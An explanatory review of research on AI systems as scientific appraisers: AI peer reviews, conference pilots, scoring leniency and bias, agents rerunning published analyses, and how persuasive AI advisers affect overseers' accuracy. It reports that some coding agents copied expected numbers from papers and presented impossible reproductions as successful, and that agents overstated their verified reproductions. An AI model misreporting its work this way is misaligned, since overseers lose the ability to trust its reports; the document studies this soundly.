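| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
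| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models did not differ significantly from the top-rated human. All three models made incorrect criticisms more often than that reviewer. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen of the reviewer's.

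These percentages don't account for the number of criticisms in each review. Human reviews contained 8.8 on average and AI reviews 4.2, partly because AI reviews were limited to five. The top-rated human reviewers made 544 criticisms that met all three standards and GPT-5.2 made 259, counting a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. An author would therefore have learned more from the best human review, but a higher share of GPT-5.2's criticisms were worth acting on.

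GPT-5.2's lead also comes mostly from significance, which the experts agreed on least. When two experts rated the same criticism, they gave the same significance rating 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% for correctness. Random disagreement should average out over hundreds of criticisms, but if the experts shared a preference for the AI reviewers' format, with its headline claim and quotations, it would still skew the ratings.

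### What AI reviewers miss and what they add

The researchers also measured how often reviewers made the same points. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and used a language model to judge whether both raised the same problem with the same part of the paper. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were AI systems and 3% when both were people.

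Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews. Two four-point reviews that agree completely match on 4 of their 16 possible pairs of points, or 25%, while two nine-point reviews that agree completely match on only 9 of 81, or 11%. Even allowing for this, the AI reviewers came much closer to complete agreement than people did. The AI reviewers still differed from one another, since one raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms on average and three together raised 46%.

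A second human reviewer raised only 26% of the first one's criticisms. Replacing one person on a panel of three with an AI system would therefore reduce the variety of criticisms only slightly, while replacing all three would reduce it considerably. The AI reviewers also made criticisms that no human reviewer had raised. These were 26% of the AI criticisms, and the experts judged 82% of them correct.

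Kim, Yoon and colleagues used the scientists' written comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was a lack of knowledge about what is normal in a field. For example, a review generated by GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert replied that the collaboration at CERN keeps those details internally and that nobody expects authors to publish them. The criticism was probably useless to a journal editor, but an overseer outside the field might want to know that outsiders cannot reproduce the analysis, even if that is normal in the field.

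AI reviewers also overlook things that are in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction in an eight-line passage. The scientists made 37 comments about oversights of this kind. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the models' limited memory for long documents. A model that has read many files must summarise the earlier ones to make room, and can lose details it needs later.

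The AI reviewers were better than human reviewers at tedious work, such as checking statistical assumptions and reading code. For a paper on simulating electrons, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and found that a reader couldn't tell which version of the method the authors had run. An expert was impressed and admitted that they don't usually check code because it takes too long.

The researchers built PeerReview Bench to test newer models without another 469 hours of expert time. It uses a language model to do the rating that the experts had done. The newer models did not clearly improve on the older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had an F1 score of 50.5%, compared with 50.9% for Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%, compared with 47.4% for GPT-5.2.

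These scores are hard to interpret. The AI judge rated 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as meeting all three standards, whereas human experts had rated only 60% that way, so the judge seems far too generous to that model. But part of the score depends on how many of the human reviewers' good criticisms a model also raises. Human reviewers raise only about a quarter of one another's points, so even an excellent reviewer would score low on that part.

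### An AI review for every paper

AAAI, another large AI conference, tried AI reviewing on live submissions in 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which produced one AI review for each of the 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review. This took less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The AI reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewers.

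The system examined each paper in five stages covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check mathematics and could search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Authors, reviewers and senior committee members could fill in a questionnaire about any review of their papers, human or AI. They rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2, and the organisers received 5,834 responses. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria and worse on three. These are the largest advantages and all three disadvantages:

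| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggests improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Contains technical errors | 0.22 worse |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

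The size of these gaps may be misleading, because different people rated the two kinds of review. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly, perhaps because the reviews criticise their own work, averaging all the responses makes human reviews look worse. Biswas and colleagues report that both authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews, and that authors did so more strongly, so the direction of the gaps is probably right. But participation was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond.

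The survey also measured preference rather than accuracy. A reader who believes that a review identified a technical error may not have checked whether the error is real, and a preference for AI reviews may partly reflect how persuasive they are.

Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked something a human would probably have noticed. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

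The pilot's own benchmark, SPECS, shows a similar pattern. The researchers planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the errors about a paper's significance. The stage that checked significance had found 53% of these, so the system left out some errors it had already found when it combined its notes into the final review.

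### Leniency and compressed scores

The AAAI system gave no scores, but many AI reviewers do, and their scores have often been too high. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review 60 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. GPT gave an average score of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3.

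Language-model reviews do the most damage when they compress scores, giving strong and weak papers nearly the same rating. High scores alone need not matter. If a conference used one model for every review and accepted the top quarter of papers, adding three points to every score would not change which papers it accepted. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) compared reviews written entirely by a language model with real reviews that showed signs of AI help. The fully automated reviews compressed the ratings so much that they failed to separate good papers from bad ones. Reviewers who used AI were much less lenient than the fully automated reviews, but still more lenient towards weak papers than reviewers who didn't use it.

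The AI-assisted reviews in their data did not favour AI-assisted papers once the researchers accounted for paper quality. Before that adjustment, they gave AI-assisted papers 0.63 points more than unassisted reviews did, but gave other papers only 0.25 points more. Leniency towards weak papers could produce such a gap even if reviewers ignored whether AI helped write them. For example, suppose that AI help with reviewing adds 0.8 points to a weak paper's score and nothing to a strong one's. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 30% of other papers are weak, the average increases are 0.64 and 0.24 points.

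Newer models vary widely in how lenient they are. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of them "weak accept" or better, Gemini 4 Argon 80%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 17% and Claude Haiku 5.5 7%. ICLR had accepted 27.4% of submissions the year before. The models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66. All of them ran at a low reasoning setting, so they may do better with more computing time. But an overseer can learn very little from an AI reviewer's recommendation to accept a paper without knowing which model made it and how often that model recommends acceptance.

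Baumann and colleagues also compared review scores with acceptance decisions for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and one AI-generated review. Human scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82, and AI scores with an AUC of 0.71. These results are weaker evidence for human reviewers than they appear, because the people who made the decisions had read the reviews and may have ignored those that looked machine-written. Only 21% of reviews at the conference were AI-generated, so most papers probably had more human scores than AI scores, and averaging more scores reduces noise. NeurIPS also found such acceptance decisions very unreliable.

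### Does AI help change which papers get in?

If using AI makes some reviewers more lenient, a paper's acceptance depends partly on who happens to review it. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, looked for this effect at ICLR 2024. A commercial detector classified at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews as AI-assisted. These reviews gave scores that were on average 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same paper.

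To estimate the effect on acceptance, the researchers matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review to a paper on a similar topic that had none. Both papers had the same number of reviews and the same scores, except for one. For example, a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 might be matched to one with human scores of 6, 5 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points.

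The borderline figure needs some caution because the researchers divided the papers into seven groups by score, and the effect stood out in the borderline group. Its p-value of 0.024 would not be significant after a standard correction for seven comparisons. Matching also cannot rule out that reviewers who use AI are more generous anyway, perhaps because they are less experienced or in a hurry.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, where the organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper or draft the review. Acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy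 were 5.5 to 7% longer.

Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. A detector classified 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the permissive policy. The two groups therefore differed less in their AI use than the organisers intended, so a modest effect of AI-written judgments could have gone unnoticed.

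The two results can both be right. Using a model to help read papers and polish reviews seems to have little effect on verdicts, at least at ICML. The higher acceptance rate at ICLR 2024 may have come from reviewers who relied on a model for more of the judging, from the weaker models of that time, or from the kind of reviewer who used them.

### Famous institutions and disclosed AI use

An AI reviewer may also be influenced by the authors' institutions. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two AI reviewers on ICLR 2025 submissions and found that they favoured prestigious institutions over unknown ones. Leysen and colleagues cite two other audits in which identical manuscripts got higher ratings when attributed to authors at prestigious institutions, but note that Alharbi's audit did not find this effect.

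Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but a published paper lists them on the first page. An overseer who uploads the paper for a model to appraise therefore gives the model names and affiliations that may bias its answer. Deleting them first is easy, although the model might still recognise a well-known paper.

Leysen and colleagues ran a similar test with statements about AI use, which ICLR now requires in every submission. They replaced the statement in each of the 150 papers in their sample and left everything else unchanged. None of the six AI reviewers gave significantly lower ratings when the statement disclosed AI help with writing, coding or research design. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, three reviewers lowered their ratings significantly, by up to half a point out of 10.

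All six models rated papers lower when a statement described the papers as entirely the work of AI. This penalty ranged from 0.22 to 4.12 points and was largest for Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave only a rating. When Gemini had to write a review first, its penalty fell to 0.51 points, perhaps because writing the review made its rating depend more on the paper itself.

The AI reviewers gave the same experiments a lower rating when a statement said that an AI agent had run them, even though they found nothing wrong, though one could argue that doubting such experiments is reasonable. Authors who expect a lower rating have a reason to understate what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer accepted the top 27.4% of papers. Where the agent statement had significantly lowered ratings, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage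 points higher with the statement than when the papers were simply reviewed again. The researchers suggest that conferences keep requiring the statement but not show it to AI reviewers. They did not test human reviewers, who may have the same bias.

### The dispute over deployment

The argument for using AI reviewers starts from the growing workload of human review. Submissions to AAAI doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and the organisers had to recruit over 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Biswas and colleagues argue that AI can already help under these conditions and that it complements human reviewers. Their pilot added an AI review that cost almost nothing and that decision-makers could ignore. Most respondents found it useful.

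Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews because they fail two minimum conditions. The conditions are that an AI reviewer must preserve the variety of opinions a panel provides, and that authors must not be able to raise its scores without improving the science.

Researchers measured how varied the reviews were by converting each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. Different AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. GPT-5.1's reviews of different papers also resembled one another more than human reviews did (0.65 against 0.47), partly because it reused stock questions that would fit any paper. In real ICLR 2026 reviews, however, the gap between AI and human reviews of different papers was much smaller (0.486 against 0.467).

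To test the second condition, Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 papers without adding experiments. AI reviewers then scored the papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a 1-to-10 scale. A supporter of AI reviewing could argue that clearer papers deserve higher scores, and the rewriting model did have an earlier AI review to work from. Baumann and colleagues respond that the changes were mostly stylistic, such as more hedging and more emphatic words, and that many of the more substantial edits added interpretations that the results did not support.

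Human review is worth defending even though reviewers are inconsistent, because different people make different mistakes and a panel can correct some of them. AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw 40% of the time. All three would miss it in about 6% of papers if they missed it independently, but in 40% if they always missed it in the same papers.

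This is a strong argument against replacing a panel with several AI reviewers. It is much weaker against the AAAI pilot, which added one AI review to at least two human ones and gave no score for authors to inflate. Baumann and colleagues cite the pilot in support of their position, because its respondents regarded AI reviews as a complement to human ones. The two sides therefore disagree less about replacing people than about whether to show decision-makers an AI review before testing how it affects them. Only 14% of committee members thought the AI review had changed their view, but people are not always aware of what influenced them.

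Supporters can also point out that reviewers will use AI whatever the rules are, as the ICML survey showed, and that a labelled review from a tested system is better than an unlabelled one from an unknown prompt. Baumann and colleagues accept that bans are hard to enforce and do not ask for one. They want conferences to offer well-tested tools that assist reviewers, and to leave the judgment to people. Before any system influences decisions, they want organisers to test whether authors can manipulate it, show that its false-alarm rate is acceptably low, and publish its prompts and model versions. They answer the objection that AI will improve by saying that future improvement is no reason to deploy a system that fails now. Their critics have a point about the speed of progress, since the models in these studies were already behind the best ones by late 2026, but the newer models that Leysen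 and colleagues tested still disagreed widely.

Some conferences have used AI in ways that keep it further from the acceptance decision. ICLR gave reviewers AI feedback on their drafts in 2025. ICML offered authors PAT, Google's error-finding tool, before the 2026 deadline and kept its comments from reviewers. Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* that 31% of surveyed authors with experimental results said the comments had prompted them to run new experiments. The tool's makers and the conference's chairs wrote the report, so they had an interest in a good result. Mistaken criticisms do less harm when they go only to authors, who know their own paper and can dismiss them before anyone else sees them.

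A more direct test is under way at NeurIPS, which in 2026 randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with a language model and little guidance, or with a language model and structured guidance. The senior committee members who assess the reviews do not know which condition produced them. The experiment should show whether experienced readers consider AI-assisted reviews better, but it may not show whether those reviews are more accurate, because a senior member who has not checked the paper in detail can miss the same flaws the reviewer missed.

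## Checking a finding by rerunning its analysis

An AI agent that has a paper's dataset can directly check whether the published numbers came from the data. It writes and runs an analysis to test the paper's claim, then compares its own estimate with the published one. A reviewer who only reads the paper can check only whether its numbers are consistent with each other. Some AI reviewers also run code, but mostly on numbers printed in the paper.

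The agent can test reproducibility by running the original code or by rebuilding the analysis from the paper's methods section. It can also test robustness by choosing its own way to check the claim, in which case a different answer doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake.

### From the dataset to a comparison

The agent first needs the data, which SCORE's researchers found for only about a quarter of papers. Even a complete package of data and code can be hard to run. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes packages in which one script creates a file that another needs, with no note of which to run first. Other scripts look for data in a folder that exists only on the original author's computer.

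The agent then has to turn the claim into a specific analysis by deciding whom to include, how to measure the outcome, and which model and control variables to use. Papers often omit some of these details. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 economics and political science papers, but not the code or results. One paper left out which number in its dataset stood for Democrats. Claude Opus 4.6 incorrectly assumed 100, and GPT-5.4 correctly assumed 200. A wrong guess can make a sound result look irreproducible, and a lucky one hides the gap in the paper.

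Finally, the agent compares the results, often after converting them to a common scale. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, a t statistic with df degrees of freedom converts to Cohen's d like this:

d = 2t / √df

A t-statistic of 2.5 with 98 degrees of freedom converts to an effect size (d) of 0.51. A reanalysis with the same degrees of freedom needs a t between about 2.25 and 2.75 to come within 0.05 of that, so a few different decisions about which participants to exclude could put it outside that range. Errors can also occur in the conversion. In one reanalysis project, an agent reported a rank-sum statistic of 15 as if it were a z-score, which produced a d of about 40,000. Smaller conversion errors might be harder to spot.

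### Reanalysing 180 studies

In that project, Holtdirk and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 180 SCORE studies in psychology, economics and political science. For each study, the model received a one-sentence claim, the data and the full paper, but not the authors' code. The researchers told it to commit to one reasonable analysis and not to copy any published statistic. It analysed each study five times, and the researchers averaged the effect sizes and took the majority conclusion. They got a usable effect size for 169 studies.

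SCORE's human analysts had already reanalysed some of the same studies, which allows a comparison:

| | Same conclusion as the paper | Effect size within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Model, all 169 studies | 80% | 24% |
| Model, studies that people had reanalysed | 95% | 40% |
| People, the same studies | 83% | 28% |

The first version of the project covered only 76 studies and reported that the model reached the paper's conclusion in 96% of them and recovered the effect size in 41%, compared with 74% and 34% for people. The model did much worse in the larger sample. The second row of the table covers about 82 studies, so the figures imply that the model matched the conclusion in only about two-thirds of the other 87, and the effect size in about one in ten. For some studies, the original data were unavailable and the model used replication data instead, which may explain part of the drop.

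### The pull towards the published answer

A 95% match rate alone cannot show that the model analysed the data accurately. Every claim in the project stated the direction of the published effect, so the model may have favoured an answer it had already seen. An agent that always answered "same conclusion" would have scored 100%.

The human comparison does not settle the question either. If people were right whenever they departed from the published conclusion, then 17% of the conclusions were wrong. The model departed from only 5%, so it must have confirmed at least 12 of every 17 wrong ones. But people may have departed from sound conclusions because they chose worse analyses. They were free to choose their own approach, while the model was instructed to follow the methods section. This difference could also explain why the model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but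 only 0.11 with the human ones.

Holtdirk and colleagues found no sign that the model had memorised the results. It reported knowing 14 of the papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled came within 0.20 of the published value. The match was 82% when the model was told to expect the claim to hold up and 77% when it was told to be sceptical. Removing the methods section, or everything except the abstract, also made little difference. These checks and the low match on effect sizes make crude copying unlikely. They cannot rule out a subtler influence, because the claim revealed the expected direction in every version.

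*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents on 221 tasks drawn from 54 papers, such as finding a particular coefficient. The agents were given the original data and code, with identifying details removed. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% right and OpenAI's Codex got 62.1%. Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and both agents recognised this every time.

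The researchers then gave the agents the paper itself as well. Accuracy over all tasks rose slightly, but Claude Code now recognised only 63% of the impossible tasks and Codex 90%. When the agents missed an impossible task, they tended to copy the expected number from the paper, although they could not have calculated it. An overseer would have seen what looked like a successful reproduction, even though the analysis had not been run.

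A further prompt asked the agents to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the paper. Compared with the test in which the agents had the paper but not this prompt, Claude Code's rate of recognising impossible tasks rose from 63% to 70%, while Codex's fell from 90% to 60%. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the prompt made both agents worse, but for Claude Code they compare it with the test in which the agent had no paper. With ten tasks and three attempts at each, the clearest result is that Claude Code did worse once it could see the paper's answer.

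Agents can recover many published results without seeing them. Kohler and colleagues hid the results from their agents because agents in early versions of their system often copied the published numbers. Their best agent still got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, whereas guessing "positive" every time would have got 68%. More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval.

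A single mismatch is hard to interpret even when the results are hidden. When the researchers repeated the whole process on 20 papers, estimates from different runs differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in between a quarter and a third of comparisons. An overseer who saw only one run could mistake this variation for a problem with the paper.

### Tests with findings known to be wrong

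Suppose that 80 of 100 published conclusions are right and 20 depend on errors. A perfect appraiser would agree with 80 of them, while one that approved everything would agree with all 100. Only a test that includes findings known to be bad can rank the perfect appraiser higher.

Many tests leave out findings that can't be reproduced. CORE-Bench, an early benchmark for rerunning published code, includes only reproducible results, as *ReplicatorBench* (2026) points out. The benchmark in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) has the same restriction, and agents fell well short of reliably reproducing its 85 claims. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) planted errors in working code, but agents had to repair the code and recover the original results, which doesn't test whether they would question a published number.

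Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a better test, *REPRO-Bench*, from 112 social science papers that people had already tried to reproduce. Each paper has a score from 1 (main findings irreproducible) to 4 (main findings fully reproducible). Twenty papers scored 1, and another 36 had minor inconsistencies or coding errors. The best existing agent gave the right score for 21.4% of papers, which is worse than choosing at random. The researchers' own agent reached 36.6%.

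Zhang and colleagues raised this to 44.6% by using separate agents to set up the software, run the code and score the results. Answering "fully reproducible" every time would have been right for 43% of the papers. Their system gave the lowest score to 17 of the 20 irreproducible papers, but also to 32 of the other 92, so only about a third of its "irreproducible" verdicts were correct. In most of the wrong verdicts, the system had failed to install the software, run the right scripts or find the output. It used GPT-4o, which is now very old. Newer agents are much better at getting code to run, so they should make fewer of these errors, but that would not show that they can spot a wrong finding.

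Rerunning the authors' code can hide an error, because faulty code gives the same faulty answer each time. Hu and colleagues describe a study whose code gave the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". Fixing this changed the main findings significantly, but an agent that only ran the code would have reproduced the published numbers. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to read the code and compare it with the methods described in the paper.

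A cleaner test of how much a paper's reported result influences an agent would use pairs of papers. Researchers could take a study with a known result, make a copy that reports the opposite, and give an agent the same data with each version. An accurate agent would reach the same answer both times. If an agent's answer changed to match the paper, the difference would measure the influence directly. Neither Holtdirk and colleagues nor Alizadeh and colleagues ran this test.

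### A "replication compiler"

Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science*, propose a system that turns a paper's description of its methods into working code, much as a compiler turns a programmer's text into instructions for a machine. It needs the paper, the dataset and a codebook that explains the variables, and it works in a loop:

1. A language model summarises the target table or figure and matches the paper's variables to columns in the data.
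2. It writes code, and the system runs it.
3. The model scores the output from 0 to 100 for how closely it matches the published version. Below 95, it lists the differences and revises the code, for up to 100 attempts.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 rerun the analysis in a 1996 sociology paper about which kinds of music Americans dislike. The best scores were 74, 63 and 85 for the three tables and 95 for the figure. In one early attempt at the first table, the code treated ethnicity as missing for 93% of respondents, which left one model with 37 people instead of 756. The best attempt reproduced the general pattern, with an education coefficient of −0.332 compared with −0.322 in the paper, but some significance levels still differed. The exercise cost about $55. Two students who did the same work by hand took about 45 hours and got broadly comparable results.

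When a system keeps revising its analysis to match a published table, any error in the table makes a correct analysis score badly, and the system tries to "improve" it. Repeated attempts also make lucky matches more likely. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of landing near a single published number by accident, 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of doing so at least once. A whole table is much harder to match by luck, so a close match on dozens of numbers is still informative. The students noticed that they too were tempted to chase a match, since the paper was vague about some variables and they could have kept adjusting them until the numbers fitted.

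The system is more useful for finding what a paper left out. Kubota and colleagues recommend that authors run it before submitting a paper, and that people investigate when differences persist after many attempts. An overseer should also ask to see the first attempt that ran properly, because the system has had more chances to fit later attempts to the published answer.

### Rerunning machine-learning papers

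Machine-learning results often take a lot of computing power to reproduce because the agent may have to train a model. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the code, data and trained model were available. This fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself and to 15% when it had to write the code. The test did not include Claude, GPT or Gemini, so it probably understates what the best agents can do.

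The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They reported 128 successful reproductions, while a separate language model that examined the logs and output files confirmed 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43, but only 10 of its runs passed the audit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash undercounted, reporting 19 when 27 passed. In another 76 runs, an agent followed the method but did not reproduce the published number. Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent, chance or the paper caused the mismatch, because no person tried to reproduce the same results on the same machines.

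Rerunning an analysis several times independently can help check a finding, though the results may disagree. In Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, which had over 1,200 human participants, coding agents tried to reproduce the major claims of papers from that conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the 2,226 papers examined and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Some attempts ran at a smaller scale than the original experiments, so a failure was not always evidence against the paper.

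### When the result reproduces but the finding is false

Even a perfect rerun cannot detect fabricated data or a fluke result. Kubota and colleagues call reproducibility "a reliability check, not a validity proof". They cite a project on 110 strategic management papers in which many results could be reproduced, but far fewer held up in other time periods or under other analyses.

Agents can also do some of this further testing. *ReplicatorBench* tests whether they can replicate social and behavioural claims using new data. This is feasible when suitable data already exist, such as a later wave of the same survey. For most laboratory experiments, someone still has to recruit new participants and rerun the study.

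## What goes wrong when the appraiser is persuasive

Tests of AI ratings, forecasts, reviews and reruns mostly measure how often the system is right. But an overseer's conclusions also depend on which of the system's verdicts they accept. A fluent, detailed explanation can make a verdict easier to accept whether or not it is correct, so an appraiser can become more convincing without making its overseers more accurate.

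### When an overseer adds accuracy

Suppose an appraiser answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a finding would replicate, and is right 80% of the time. An overseer who accepts every verdict is also right 80% of the time. An overseer who accepts 90% of the right verdicts and 90% of the wrong ones, and reverses the rest, is right 74% of the time. Out of 100 verdicts, they keep 72 of the 80 right ones and correct 2 of the 20 wrong ones.

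An overseer with some ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones can do better. If they accept 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, they keep 76 and correct 8, and end at 84%. In general, if the appraiser is right with probability a, and the overseer accepts a share r of the right verdicts and a share w of the wrong ones,

final accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

When the appraiser is right more than half the time, the overseer can add accuracy only if wrong verdicts convince them less often than right ones do. Even that may not be enough. At 80% accuracy there are four right verdicts for every wrong one, so the overseer must reject wrong verdicts more than four times as often as right ones to come out ahead. With rejection rates of 40% and 5%, the ratio is eight. If the appraiser were right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19, and the same overseer would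 lower the accuracy:

| Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Final accuracy, appraiser right 80% | Final accuracy, appraiser right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| 95% | 60% | 84% | 92% |
| 99% | 95% | 80% | 94% |

The overseer in the last row finds almost everything convincing. They do little harm but add nothing, so their accuracy is the same as the appraiser's. That may be acceptable if someone has measured the appraiser's accuracy on similar papers. On an unfamiliar kind of paper, nobody knows how often the appraiser is wrong, and this overseer would not find out.

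The formula also overstates overseers' accuracy in one respect, because rejecting a wrong verdict automatically gives the right answer only when the verdict is yes-or-no. An overseer who rejects a wrong RoB 2 rating still has to choose between two others.

### Advisers who are wrong half the time

Researchers have studied persuasive advisers mainly to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In a consultancy experiment, an adviser argues for one of two answers and a judge decides whether to believe it. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer in half the cases. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Khan and colleagues (2024) that used language models of different strengths as advisers. Judges agreed more often with the stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

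A more persuasive adviser can make the judge less accurate. Suppose an adviser is right half the time, and convinces the judge in 70% of the cases where it is right (r) and 40% of those where it is wrong (w). The judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between r and w, which comes to 65%. If a more persuasive adviser, also right half the time, raises these figures to 85% and 70%, the gap halves and accuracy falls to 57.5%.

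But if the same two advisers were right 80% of the time, the judge would score 68% with the weak adviser and 74% with the strong one, because most of the extra agreement would be with right answers. Accuracy therefore falls in consultancy experiments partly because they are designed so that the adviser is wrong far more often than a useful appraiser would be.

Recchia and colleagues make a related criticism of consultancy as a baseline for other methods of supervision. The baseline is easy to beat because a judge who always defers is right only half the time. In practice, an overseer usually knows or can guess the system's real answer and believes the system is mostly right. That belief can bias the overseer before they check anything. A model told to defend a wrong answer may also argue for it less effectively than for an answer it chose itself.

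Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic version, called open consultancy, in which the adviser picks the answer it argues for. But their judges were weaker language models, so the results are weak evidence of how people respond.

### Advisers who are usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested people in this more realistic situation, with an AI system they described as usually but not always correct. They looked for automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. They also looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

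In their first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four. Before the conversation, half the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

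Talking to the model helped participants, but accepting all its answers would have helped more. They finished with 71% accuracy, compared with 75% for the model alone. According to the published totals, participants correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions the model got wrong. For their overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have agreed with about 82% of the model's right answers. They therefore rejected wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones, but to beat a model that is right 75% of the time, they needed to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate.

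Even the 38% overstates how often people caught a mistake. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, after earlier giving the wrong one. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, had apparently picked the right answer by accident, or had relied on outside knowledge. In the remaining 40, people drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Such questioning would work less well against a model that was wrong but consistent.

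Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Those participants also had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329), probably because the model was usually right and they trusted it less.

The second experiment gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and its supporting argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. One group also received a list of suggested questions to look up, also written by GPT-4. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

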